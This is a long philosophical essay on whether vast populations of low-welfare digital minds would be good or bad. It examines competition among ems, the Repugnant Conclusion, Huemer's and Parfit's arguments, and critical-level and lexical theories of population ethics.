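It isn't obvious how to value such short lives. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, describes an em that goes on holiday every day. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers nothing but holidays and starts work in a very good mood. Suppose the holiday is worth 5 units of wellbeing a day and each copy's work is worth −0.1. The daily total is 5 − 100 = −95. Counting the remembered holidays as part of each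 copy's life would give a large positive total, but it would count the same holidays a thousand times.

*Superintelligence 18* summarises the chapter as saying that digital minds might live much like slaves without legally being slaves, and that employers might select the ones who like it. One participant in the reading group thought it would be easy to find people willing to make such copies, because an egoist who doesn't identify with his copies might agree without asking how they will be treated. His consent would not protect the copies, because he lacks the concern that Hanson's lawyer had for hers.

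### Minds that edit themselves

Alexander is more confident than Bostrom that competition would remove what we value. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes how, when everyone competes for one thing, anyone who sacrifices something else to get more of it gains an advantage, so the others must make the same sacrifice or lose. In the end everyone has made the sacrifice, and nobody is further ahead of the others than before. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination have slowed this process so far, and Alexander expects technology to weaken all three.

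In his *Disneyland* post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander says he is "pretty sure" that Malthusian competition among digital minds that can edit themselves and each other necessarily removes everything that isn't directly productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. Hanson's argument relied on finding one capable lawyer in ten thousand who would accept a low wage. If Alexander is right, a programmer could create such a lawyer by editing a mind, without waiting for a suitable person to turn up.

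Alexander's review of *The Age of Em* on Slate Star Codex gives examples. Hanson had suggested that ems might suppress their sexuality to save time and attention. Alexander thinks this would happen almost immediately, since antidepressants can already do it. Stimulants would come next, because they can't damage an em's heart and an employer can use a backup to restore a mind that goes wrong. An em whose thoughts drifted towards philosophy would get a higher dose. Finally, employers might control the reward centres of their workers' brains, leaving them unable to want anything except the current task. Alexander sees almost no difference between this and what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which automated companies trade only with each other and no person benefits.

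But a hedonist would see an enormous difference. If the controllers set the reward high, a trillion workers would spend their lives in bliss, and on the total view combined with hedonism, their world would be better than nearly any other. Alexander partly concedes this when he compares the result to a weaker version of turning everything into "hedonium", meaning matter arranged to produce pleasure. An objective-list theorist would side with Alexander. The case that editing would remove love and art is therefore stronger than the case that it would make workers unhappy.

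Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underrates how useful human behaviour is. Breaks make people more productive, apparently whatever their motivation. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who only do the task in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build social relations, which love and sex can help with. Since all these traits helped our ancestors compete, Hanson expects designers to repair and reuse them before discarding them. He adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, is the sort of person the em economy would copy, "pretty much just as he is".

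This reply is good for early ems, whose brains nobody yet understands well enough to redesign, but weaker for later ones. People need breaks because human brains tire, and a brain that didn't tire would need them less. A commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, and that its designers could live off a 5% licence fee, so there would be plenty of money to look for such improvements. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances, and his disagreement with Alexander is partly about how long the early period would last.

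### What might survive

Art and play might survive in a competitive future because they work as signals. Only a fit peacock can bear the burden of a large tail, so peahens can rely on the tail as a sign of fitness, and some human extravagance may likewise show off health, skill or wealth. If future minds still need to prove such qualities, they might keep singing and joking. Bostrom takes the idea seriously but gives three reasons for doubt. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they can reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds might prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. Third, signalling might not preserve anything good, since many extravagant displays have no value in themselves. He mentions the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest,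 whose chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

Beren Millidge makes a more general objection in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026). Humans evolved under harsh Malthusian competition, so such competition can produce creatures with human values. Curiosity and play help learners explore, friendship helps in hard times, and anger deters cheating. Competition also doesn't leave one winning design everywhere, because when one type becomes common, others gain an advantage by specialising against it. Millidge lists conditions under which such values should reappear among AIs, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings, memory of who cheated, and limited computing power. Limited computing power matters because a mind that could calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit it would not need a rule against betrayal.

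A commenter on the LessWrong version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, doubted that even useful activities would keep their value. A sufficiently strategic AI could work out when exploring or cooperating pays, and do it without curiosity or affection. The commenter cares about friendship that someone values for its own sake. Millidge's argument still refutes the claim that Malthusian competition necessarily removes everything we value, because such competition once produced much of it. But it doesn't refute Bostrom, who says only that conditions might change, and Millidge himself names several ways AIs might fail to meet the conditions.

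Another objection is that a digital mind may need very few resources to have a good life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If happiness takes so few resources, a competitor would gain little by removing it. Still, in a strict enough competition, a small disadvantage matters. Suppose two lineages start at the same size, but one produces 0.1% fewer copies in each round because it enjoys music. After 1,000 rounds, its rival would be 2.7 times as large, and after 10,000 rounds about 22,000 times as large. Pleasures that use few resources would last much longer than those that use many, but only pleasures that don't reduce growth overall would be safe.

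Even if competition removed every unproductive pleasure, the remaining lives need not be bad. Suppose a worker's day contains 6 units of pleasure from friends and music, 1 from the work itself, and 3 of pain from loneliness, grief and boredom, for a net value of 4. Removing only the friends and music lowers it to −2. But loneliness, grief and boredom also distract people from work, so removing everything unproductive would remove them too, leaving the day worth 1. Cutting everything unproductive, both good and bad, therefore moves welfare towards zero. Welfare falls below zero only if some kind of suffering is productive or too expensive to remove. Examples would be the fear that Caplan thought might drive ems to work harder and the pain of constant effort on Bostrom's treadmill. Alexander's argument from unproductive pleasures gives no reason to expect either.

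### Losing everything or losing ground

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for minds that keep consciousness and their hobbies, and he distinguishes two ways others could outcompete them. Competitors might gradually take all the eudaemonic agents' resources, causing them to die out. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking.

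Suppose the eudaemonic agents own 1,000 units of wealth and keep it forever, while their rivals start with 1 unit and double it every year. After twenty years the eudaemonic agents own less than 0.1% of everything, although none of them is poorer. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the rivals have used up resources that could have supported far more good lives. If the rivals aren't conscious, that missed opportunity is the only loss. If they are miserable, their suffering adds to the loss. If their lives are slightly good, someone who holds the total view has to weigh them against the lives those resources could otherwise have supported. Bostrom allows that unconscious, property-owning robots could even be a benefit, if they made more resources available in total.

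Eudaemonic agents might be able to avoid being outcompeted by employing mindless workers and keeping the pleasures for themselves. Carlsmith distinguishes between the labour that earns resources, the values that direct that labour, and the things those values favour. An owner with good values could let her machines compete as ruthlessly as anyone's and spend the proceeds on art and friendship later, so her values would be no more of a handicap than a rival's.

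Carlsmith argues that the plan fails against agents that value growth for its own sake. Such an agent might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while the music lover would want to keep the galaxy for concerts. She can't persuade it to slow down, because it has nothing it would rather do with the galaxy. Bostrom adds that stronger rivals may steal from eudaemonic agents, that their own descendants may come to want other things, and that each of them may rely on the others to do what is needed to preserve their kind. He concludes that if competition does tend to eliminate eudaemonic agents, only a singleton could stop it.

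## The total view and the defence of large, poor populations

On the total view, a trillion drab lives worth 0.001 each are worse than a billion lives worth 10 each, but more than ten trillion of them would be better. Many people take this as a reason to reject the total view. The philosopher Huemer, in *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), accepts the view and calls the Repugnant Conclusion "one of the few genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics". He thinks that the conclusion follows from principles nearly everybody accepts and that the feeling against it is unreliable, though he doesn't find drab lives attractive.

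### The mere addition argument

Parfit devised the best-known argument for the conclusion. It starts with ten very happy people at welfare level 100. Adding ten people at level 1, whose lives are slightly good and who take nothing from the others, hardly seems to make things worse. Next, all twenty people move to level 51, just above the previous average of 50.5. Total and average welfare have risen and the inequality has gone, so this looks like an improvement. Twenty more people are then added at level 1, and repeating these steps eventually produces a very large population whose lives are only slightly good.

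| Round | People added at level 1 | Population | Everyone's level after equalising | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 51 | 1,020 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 27 | 1,080 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 15 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 80 | 160 | 9 | 1,440 |
| 5 | 160 | 320 | 6 | 1,920 |
| 6 | 320 | 640 | 4 | 2,560 |
| 7 | 640 | 1,280 | 3 | 3,840 |

No single round looks objectionable, but together they replace ten superb lives with 1,280 lives at level 3. Adding people at level 0.1 and running more rounds would lower that level further.

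Parfit saw a possible gap in the first step. Perhaps the enlarged population isn't worse than the original, but isn't better or equally good either. In that case, improving on it need not produce something better than the original. Huemer closes the gap by letting the original people gain as well, which he calls benign addition. He compares three worlds:

- A: one million people at level 100
- A+: the same million at level 101, plus 99 million others at level 1
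- Z: the same 100 million people as in A+, all at level 3

Total welfare is 100 million in A, 200 million in A+ and 300 million in Z. A+ is better than A because the original people gain and the new people have worthwhile lives. Z is better than A+ because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. If "better than" is transitive, it follows that Z is better than A.

Few people object to the step from A+ to Z, since they would have to think that equality itself makes a world worse. Most opponents object to the step from A to A+. Huemer defends it with the principle that a world is better if everyone who would exist in either world would prefer it out of self-interest. The original million prefer A+, and the others would rather live at level 1 than not at all. He adds that even people who ignore merely possible people should prefer A+, because the original people are better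 off there. But critical-level theorists count the new people and hold that such poor lives make a world worse.

Blackorby and colleagues would also deny that anyone gains by coming into existence. Huemer replies that a woman choosing between more good years and immediate death should choose the years, even though she would have no level of welfare after dying. He thinks a good life is similarly better for her than never existing. The analogy is imperfect, because a woman who dies early loses years she could have had, whereas if her parents had never conceived her, nobody would exist to suffer the loss.

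A few philosophers reject transitivity instead. Huemer replies that someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back. His second argument doesn't involve trading. Suppose a car is better than a house, a house than a job, a job than a holiday, and a holiday than a car, and that these goods don't affect each other's value. Then a car and a job are better than a house and a holiday, because the car is better than the house and the job is better than the holiday. But the house is also better than the job, and the holiday is better than the car, so the second pair is better than the first, which is a contradiction.

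Pummer, in *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy*, describes a version of the argument with no inequality at any stage. Each population is 100 times as large as the last, and its members' quality of life is 99.9% as high. Many people would call each step an improvement, yet about 4,600 steps lead from level 100 to level 1. Pummer considers whether each step might be only 99% "determinately" an improvement, much as there is no definite hair whose loss makes a man bald. One slightly doubtful step would hardly matter, but thousands of them might make it doubtful that the last population is better than the first. Late in his career, Parfit similarly suggested that populations with very different kinds of lives are often only imprecisely comparable. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that this view has its own unwelcome implications.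 Such replies are more plausible than denying that one particular step is an improvement, but it is still hard to believe that a hundredfold increase in people isn't worth a 0.1% loss in quality.

### More of a good thing

Huemer has other arguments that don't depend on this one. The simplest is that worthwhile lives are good, and more of a good thing is better. If every extra life at level 1 adds the same value, enough such lives will add up to more than any fixed amount of value, just as a large enough pile of dust outweighs Mount Everest.

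Huemer rejects the idea that extra lives matter less and less, as extra money does to a millionaire. Extra money matters less because it buys less welfare, and this can't be a reason for welfare itself to matter less. We also don't think the badness of miserable lives diminishes as their number grows. Suppose that we create people in batches, each with a million people at welfare level 10 and one at −10. A batch seems good, or at least not bad. But if the combined value of happy lives can never exceed a billion units, while every unhappy life keeps its full weight, then after 100 million batches the unhappy lives would cancel out the most that happy lives could ever contribute. Any further batches would make the world bad overall, even though happy people would still outnumber unhappy ones by a million to one. Huemer finds this absurd, though somebody who gives strong priority to preventing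 suffering might not.

He also argues that if anthropologists discovered that humanity was much older than we thought, we would have no less reason to prevent a nuclear war. Extra people later in history seem to have full value however many people lived before them, so he sees no reason why extra people elsewhere in space should have less.

A further argument moves from trade-offs within one life to trade-offs between people. Suppose Sue enjoys a music video and a sandwich together, which puts her at welfare level 20 for five minutes. If neither pleasure affects the other, having them one after the other, at level 10 for ten minutes, is just as good. It seems no worse if Sue has the video and Mary has the sandwich. So two people at level 10 are at least as good as one at level 20. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a huge number of people with tiny levels of welfare is at least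 as good as a smaller number with high levels.

In the difficult case, Mary exists only if she gets the sandwich. Huemer imagines that Sue disappears after five minutes and Mary, who is exactly like her, appears and enjoys the other five. He thinks this is as good as Sue living for all ten, because each half contains an equally good experience. If he is right, an employer who deleted a digital worker every night and started an identical one every morning would destroy nothing of value, provided the days went equally well. Anyone who thinks death is bad because of what a particular person loses will reject Huemer's judgment.

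Huemer also thinks we neglect people who don't yet exist. In his example, a couple with two children are considering a third, who would have a good life but would make the parents slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to have the child, and nobody minds. They have a daughter anyway, and twenty years later, at a family dinner, the friend announces that it would have been better if the daughter had never been born. This is outrageous, although everything has turned out as expected. Huemer concludes that the friend was wrong both times, and that we overlooked the daughter's interests the first time because she didn't exist yet. But we might also be outraged because the remark is cruel, which doesn't show that it is false.

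### Why the conclusion feels wrong

The strong feeling that Z is worse than A counts against all this. Huemer thinks four mental habits could produce that feeling even if Z were better. One is that we may imagine living in each world and prefer A, which ignores how many other people get to live. Another is that we can't picture large numbers. A billion years of pleasure sounds hardly more exciting than a million, so we react mostly to how well off people are and barely to how many there are.

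Thirdly, we underestimate how small quantities add up. In one study, people were more willing to wear seat belts when psychologists told them the risk of injury over a lifetime instead of the risk per trip. Huemer's own example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. After fifty folds it would be about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Lastly, we may misjudge poor lives. With so many goods and bads to weigh, we can easily mistake a life at level 2 for one at −1, and a world of lives at −1 really would be terrible.

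Pummer, in a reply to a comment on his post, doubts that trouble with large numbers fully explains the feeling. He expects that people who could imagine such numbers properly would still find the conclusion implausible. One can partly test this with a smaller case, comparing three people at level 100 with 400 people at level 1. Anyone can picture a crowd of 400, so a person who still prefers the three isn't being misled by large numbers, though they could be underrating lives at level 1. Huemer makes a similar comparison within a single life, between one second of ecstasy and a thousand years of mild pleasure. The mild pleasure seems better, which suggests that the size of the numbers does make some difference.

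If these explanations are correct, they weaken the main evidence against the claim that Z is better than A. They don't show that the claim is true, so the case for Z then depends on the positive arguments.

### Whether rival theories do better

Huemer argues that every theory designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion has worse implications. Parfit once favoured perfectionism, on which losing one of the best things in life makes an outcome worse even if the change brings people a great net benefit. If Mozart's music is one of those things, letting a few people hear it could matter more than giving millions food and medical care. Parfit also thought that no amount of lesser music could make up for losing Mozart, while admitting that Haydn is only slightly worse. On variable-value views, additional lives count for less as the population grows. The value of having a child today then depends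 on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were, even though they don't affect the child.

In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) make the bolder claim that most rival theories also imply versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. They say philosophers have missed this by comparing A and Z as if nobody else had ever lived. In practice, we always add people to a base population that our choice doesn't affect, which includes everyone who has already died.

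Suppose the base population is 1,000 people at level −10. Adding ten people at level 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding 1,000 people at level 0.1 raises it to about −5. So on the average view, it is better to add a thousand lives barely worth living than ten excellent ones. On the total view, the ten excellent lives are the better addition in this case, because they add 1,000 units instead of 100. On the average view, it would even be better to add ten people in agony at −100 along with 10,000 people at 0.1 than to add the ten excellent lives, since the average would then be about −0.9. Budolfson and Spears call this kind of result the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

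Their proof relies on a property that many theories share. If we keep adding people at one level of welfare, the overall quality of the population, as the theory measures it, gets as close as we like to that level. With enough additions the base population hardly matters, whereas a fixed number of excellent lives may do little to improve a large, miserable base. The total view, the average view and variable-value views all have this property, including versions that give extra weight to equality or to the worse off. The proof doesn't cover theories that judge a population by its worst-off member, and it covers critical-level views only if the welfare scale puts zero at the critical level.

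It also doesn't cover theories on which no amount of a lesser good can outweigh a higher one. Budolfson and Spears argue that these theories are repugnant in another way. If opera is the higher good, such a theory could favour giving one person an extra minute of opera over sparing everyone else a lifetime of severe intestinal pain.

This is a problem for anyone who adopts the average view simply to avoid the repugnant conclusion, but it doesn't make all these theories equally vulnerable. The average view implies its version of the conclusion only when the base population is very badly off, and its defenders can say that the added lives dilute an existing tragedy. The total view ranks Z above A even without a base population.

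Budolfson and Spears also suggest that the repugnant element may be any large trade of quality for quantity, which every plausible theory must sometimes accept. Cowie (2016), in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, gives a reason to doubt this. The total view can also prefer A to a smaller world whose people are as far above those in A as those in A are above those in Z. That trade is just as large, but Cowie doesn't find it repugnant in anything like the same way. This suggests that we are disturbed mainly by how the people in Z live.

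Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues (2021) argued in a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, that the conclusion receives too much attention. The group included Budolfson, Spears and several long-standing defenders of the total view. They agreed that implying the Repugnant Conclusion isn't enough to make a theory inadequate, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They also agreed that the clash between the conclusion and other plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense.

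In their statement, Zuber and colleagues take no position on the Repugnant Conclusion, the total view or population policy, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion would count in a theory's favour. They had different reasons for their shared claims. Some distrusted the intuition against the conclusion, much as Huemer does, while others thought the conclusion might be ill-defined because there may be no independent concept of a life worth living. Others argued that a theory can imply the conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice, because so large a population may never be possible. The statement is therefore good evidence that many specialists no longer treat the conclusion as a refutation of theories that imply it, but not that they accept it.

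### Are ordinary lives barely worth living?

Cowie's larger world suggests another defence of the total view. If the lives in Z disturb us, perhaps we have the wrong idea of them. Ryberg (1996), in *Is the repugnant conclusion repugnant?*, complained that philosophers rarely asked whether the conclusion was repugnant, and suggested that it wasn't unacceptable. In his later paper, Ryberg argues that a privileged person's ordinary day contains many neutral stretches and no great surplus of good experiences over bad. If so, a life barely worth living is much like a normal privileged life. One might object that people with lives so close to neutral wouldn't fear early death or prefer being awake to being unconscious, as we do. Ryberg replies that these attitudes come largely from biological drives and our habit of pursuing goals, and so don't measure net happiness.

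The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö holds a similar view about privileged people, by whom he means the affluent inhabitants of rich countries, including most readers of philosophy articles. Petersen, in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*, finds two arguments in his work. The first is that the lives in Z are like ours, so there is nothing repugnant about Z. This doesn't show whether Z is better than A, because it doesn't compare them. The second is that if our lives are like those in Z, we can't imagine lives as good as those in A, so we can't trust our feeling that A is better. Petersen replies that we can still reason about lives we can't imagine, as long as they are logically possible.

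Petersen also doubts the claim that privileged lives are near zero. He describes a man who loses an arm and has to give up golf and tennis. Chess and darts don't make up for them, but it would be strange to say that his life is no longer worth living. If his life had been only just above zero, a significant loss should have taken it below. Tännsjö replies that disabled people have often told him they had adapted and were no worse off than before. Petersen accepts that this is common, but he once taught philosophy at a day centre for people with mental illness, and those he spoke to said that their lives had become significantly worse but were still worth living. This evidence is informal, and Ryberg could say that they overrate their lives, as everyone does. But if he dismisses all such reports, it is hard to see what could count against his view.

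Petersen points out an ambiguity that may explain part of the disagreement. A life might be barely worth living because its total welfare is just above zero, or because its welfare each day is. If each day is worth 0.01 units, eighty years add up to about 292 units, well above zero. Tännsjö's comparison with ordinary lives is more plausible on the day-by-day reading, but population axiologies usually count the welfare of whole lives.

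Cowie thinks that neither side knows enough. To support Ryberg's claim, we would need a measure of good and bad experiences, records of how they are distributed over whole lives, and a way to add them up. We have nothing close to this, and Ryberg himself calls his judgement "highly impressionistic".

Cowie also examines a test that the economist Partha Dasgupta and the philosopher Clark Wolf use to argue that the zero level is quite high. They ask whether it would be all right to create a person, considering only how her life would go for her. Dasgupta concludes that zero lies above an income of two dollars a day, possibly far above it. But Cowie thinks a reasonable person could consider a child who will live on that income, with little schooling and a short life expectancy, and decide that it would be fine to create her because her life would contain the ordinary mixture of highs and lows.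 Reasonable people could therefore use the test to set zero high enough to make Z unobjectionable or low enough to make it repugnant.

Cowie concludes that we don't know what life in Z is like and so can't draw anything interesting from the Repugnant Conclusion, for or against the total view. Some philosophers, he says, are just as overconfident in the other direction when they insist that their own lives are far above zero. His doubts are much less of a problem for Huemer's positive arguments, which require only that the lives in Z be slightly good, whatever such lives are like. But applying those arguments to an actual population requires knowing whether its members' lives are above zero. Surveys offer some evidence about this for humans.

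### The cost of being close to zero

If Tännsjö and Ryberg are right, a world of lives barely worth living is much less alarming, because its inhabitants live roughly as comfortable Swedes do now. But their view also implies that comfortable Swedes are close to having lives that are bad for them, and that a small fall in welfare would make life bad for nearly everyone in such a world.

If welfare per life fell from 0.01 to −0.01, the trillion copies' total would fall from 10 billion units to −10 billion. The same fall in a population of a billion at level 10 would only reduce its total from 10 billion to 9.98 billion. Suppose that 0.01 is our best estimate for the trillion, and that it could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction. Their total could then be between −90 billion and +110 billion, while the same error would put the smaller population's total between 9.9 and 10.1 billion. A defender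 of the total view choosing between these futures therefore needs to know the welfare of the trillion far more precisely than anyone can measure it today.

Average welfare can also be slightly above zero even when nearly half the population have lives that are bad for them. If 505 billion people are at +1 and 495 billion are at −1, the total is +10 billion and the average is +0.01.

The claim that affluent people today have lives only just above zero is also hard to reconcile with Hanson's view that most poor people in history had lives well worth living. If the claim is true, and people in the past were usually worse off, most of them were probably below zero. Tännsjö accepts something close to this, since he thinks many people's lives are, on the whole, not worth living. His view makes Parfit's Z easier to accept, but it also makes a population living at subsistence less likely to qualify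 as Z, because its members' lives might not be worth living.

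## Critical levels: when a life worth living is not worth adding

Even if everyone at subsistence has a life worth living, their existence may not improve the world. On the total view it does, because that view puts the critical level at zero. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have long defended a theory that puts it higher, critical-level utilitarianism. The theory subtracts a fixed amount *c*, the critical level, from each person's lifetime welfare and adds up the results. For *N* people with average welfare *Q*, the value of an outcome is

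- critical-level view: *V* = *N* × (*Q* − *c*)

So a life between zero and *c* makes the world worse, although it is good for the person who lives it.

In the invented economy, the new illness raised the subsistence income from 10 to 12. If the neutral income is still 10, and we ignore the illness's direct effect on welfare, each of the 833 inhabitants has a lifetime welfare of about 0.18. The total view values this population at about 152. With a critical level of 0.5, its value is about −265, so it would be better if nobody lived there, even though every inhabitant's life is worth living. A person's existence would count as an improvement only if their income were above about 16.5. The critical level also lowers the ideal population, from the total view's 368 people with an income of 27 each to about 223 people with an income of 45 each.

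For the trillion copies at level 0.01, the same critical level turns a gain of 10 billion units into a loss of 490 billion.

The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as long as the lives in Z are below the critical level, and it blocks the first step of the mere addition argument. It also avoids a fault of variable-value views, on which the value of having a child today depends on how the ancient Egyptians fared, because a new life contributes its welfare minus *c*, whoever else has lived. *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) used an independence requirement of this kind to study critical-level principles for people with different birth dates and lifespans.

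### The Sadistic Conclusion

The main objection comes from Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. He shows that on this theory it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones, which he calls the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 0.5, compare two additions to the same world:

- a million lives at 0.1: 1,000,000 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −400,000
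- ten lives at −100: 10 × (−100 − 0.5) = −1,005

Under the theory, the ten people in agony are a better outcome than the million whose lives are all slightly good. By the same arithmetic, the trillion copies are about as bad as 4.9 billion people at −100. In general, the theory implies that for any population of miserable people, there is a worse one in which everybody has a life worth living.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, called the name unfair, because people who accept the theory would regret the existence of the miserable lives. They would, and the theory ranks adding nobody above adding the ten. But Parfit still couldn't see how the view could be true. The ten have good reason to wish they had never existed, while none of the million do.

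Critics who switch to the average view face the same problem, because it can also favour adding a few miserable lives over adding many good ones.

Arrhenius's second objection bears directly on poor populations. Suppose that *c* is 5 and that 100 people live at level 1, for a value of −400. Then production improves, the population triples, and everyone lives at level 3. The population is now larger, better off and still equal, but the theory counts the change as a loss because the value falls to −600.

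According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the critical level has to be high enough to avoid versions of the Repugnant Conclusion, but low enough that adding clearly good lives doesn't make the world worse. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, argues that no level works. He considers two lives, one just above the critical level and one just below, that differ by a gumdrop's worth of pleasure and a hangnail's worth of pain. If the critical level is 0.5 and the lives are at 0.51 and 0.49, about 100 trillion lives at 0.51 are better than ten billion at 100, and about 100 trillion at 0.49 are worse than ten billion at −100.

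The total view has the same problem at 0.01 and −0.01. But under that view, the lives that can add up to something worse than mass agony are at least bad for the people who live them. When *c* is positive, those lives are good, which is harder to accept.

### Counting lives among copies

Because the theory subtracts *c* once per life, the value it assigns to the same experiences depends on how many lives they are divided into. Suppose a digital worker has 1,000 days of work, each worth 0.002. If this is one life, it contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the employer instead deletes the worker every night and starts an identical copy every morning, and each day counts as a separate life, the contribution is 1,000 × (0.002 − 0.5) = −498, even though each day's experiences are the same as before. On the total view, the contribution is 2 in both cases.

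Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* develops this objection with an imaginary machine that replaces a man called Emile, a few cells at a time, with a woman called Leah. At setting 0 Emile walks out unchanged, and at setting 1,000 the person who walks out is exactly like Leah. The time before the machine is worth 5, the time after it is worth 4, and *c* is 4. The total value is 9 − 4 = 5 if this is one life and (5 − 4) + (4 − 4) = 1 if it is two. So at some setting, replacing a few more cells cuts the value from 5 to 1.

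A defender could remove the sudden drop by making the discount grow gradually with each setting. But the choice between duplicating Tutankhamun and creating a new person with a slightly better life would still depend on how far the duplicate continues the pharaoh's life. Such questions seldom arise for human beings but would arise every day in an economy where employers copy, pause and delete their workers.

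### Lives that make the world neither better nor worse

Many people think that adding a person to the world is usually neutral, an idea related to the procreative asymmetry. Suppose we express this by saying that adding any life with welfare between 0 and 0.5 leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then a world with an extra person at 0.1 would be as good as the world without her, and so would a world with her at 0.4. The two worlds that include her would therefore be equally good, although she is better off in the second.

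Broome (2000), in *Cost-benefit analysis and population*, holds that there is only one neutral level but that it may be very vague. If so, adding a person is neither definitely good nor definitely bad over a wide range of welfare levels. Bykvist (2007) notes that Broome puts this level above the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends another interpretation of neutrality, on which the worlds with and without the extra person are incommensurable. Neither is better, they aren't equally good, and people may reasonably prefer either.

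Thornley gives a rule that covers both versions. One outcome is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high at every critical level in the range. For example, suppose the range is 0 to 4, the first outcome has one person at level 5, and the second has three people at level 2. The second has the higher value at *c* = 0 (6 against 5), and the first has the higher value at *c* = 4 (1 against −6), so neither is at least as good as the other.

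If critical levels range from 0 to 0.5, the welfare of all trillion copies falls within that range. Their total value is 10 billion at a critical level of 0 and −490 billion at 0.5, so a world containing only them is neither better nor worse than an empty one, nor equally good. Raising every copy's welfare from 0.01 to 0.02 is still an improvement, because it increases the total value at every critical level. But if the number of copies doubles at the same time, the result is no longer definitely better.

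The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only in a weak sense, because two trillion copies are neither better nor worse than a billion minds at level 10. A weaker form of the Sadistic Conclusion also remains. Adding the ten people in agony is no longer better than adding the million slightly good lives, but it isn't worse.

Broome himself objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". If something good or bad happens and we also add some neutral lives, one would expect the good or bad effect to decide whether the world has improved. Suppose instead that a billion minds fall from level 10 to level 1 while making the trillion copies. The value rises from 10 billion to 11 billion at *c* = 0, but falls from 9.5 billion to −489.5 billion at *c* = 0.5. So the outcome isn't worse, although every existing mind has lost nine-tenths of its welfare and only supposedly neutral lives have been added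 to offset the loss.

*John Broome, “Weighing Lives”*, Harvard University's report of a talk he gave, describes how treating added lives as neutral could undermine our assessments of most large environmental and social policies, because these policies change the size of the future population. Giving up neutrality is not an easy solution, because we would then have to account for every future change in population.

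Rabinowicz doesn't think greediness is unacceptable. If people may reasonably welcome or regret a neutral life, such a life doesn't simply count as zero, and it is less surprising that enough of them can make a comparison hard to settle. This is a fair reply in the example of the billion minds, since a defender of the total view would welcome the change.

It is less convincing in the kind of case Thornley describes. Suppose 2.1 trillion lives at 0.01, each with some happiness and no pain, are added to the billion minds at level 10. On the range from 0 to 0.5, the resulting world is not better than one with ten billion people in agony at −100. It is hard to see how anyone could reasonably prefer the second world, where every life is terrible, to the first, where every life is good. Moving the range doesn't help, because some lives with only a little happiness, or only a little suffering, will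 still fall inside it.

Thornley instead places the imprecision within lives. If a child must eat a hundred peas to get any jelly, the trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and taking away one pea need not change that. Similarly, there may be no exact rate at which pleasure makes up for pain. A turbulent life could then be neither better nor worse than a blank one, while a drab, painless life with a little happiness would be better than a blank one whatever the rate. If so, whether adding workers at subsistence improves the world depends partly on how much they suffer. But if happiness adds up across lives, enough drab, painless lives would still outweigh any number of excellent ones.

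### Excellent lives that no number of drab lives can match

Critical levels and ranges still treat a person's welfare as a single number, so enough small amounts above the critical level eventually exceed any large amount. Other theories, such as Parfit's perfectionism, deny that drab lives add up in this way. Nebel (2022) points out in *Totalism without Repugnance* that Parfit claimed only that a world without Mozart is worse, not that it contains less well-being. In 2016 Parfit tried to defend a strong form of lexical superiority, on which some quantity of a higher good is better than any quantity of a lower one, and combined it with his appeal to imprecise comparisons.

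Nebel builds the priority into well-being itself. He starts with two lives imagined by the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart. One lasts a million years and is full of knowledge, love and pleasure. The other is like an oyster's, with hardly any consciousness and a very slight surplus of pleasure, but it can last as long as we like. McTaggart thought the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough, but Nebel disagrees. He doesn't object to trading a few very long oyster lives for many short ones, though, which suggests to him that the problem is losing the richer goods.

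He therefore represents each life by two numbers, one for important goods and one for trivial goods. We add up each kind separately and compare the totals for important goods first. A drab copy might be (0, 0.01) and an excellent life (1, 0). A trillion drab copies then total (0, 10 billion), which is worse than a population with any important goods.

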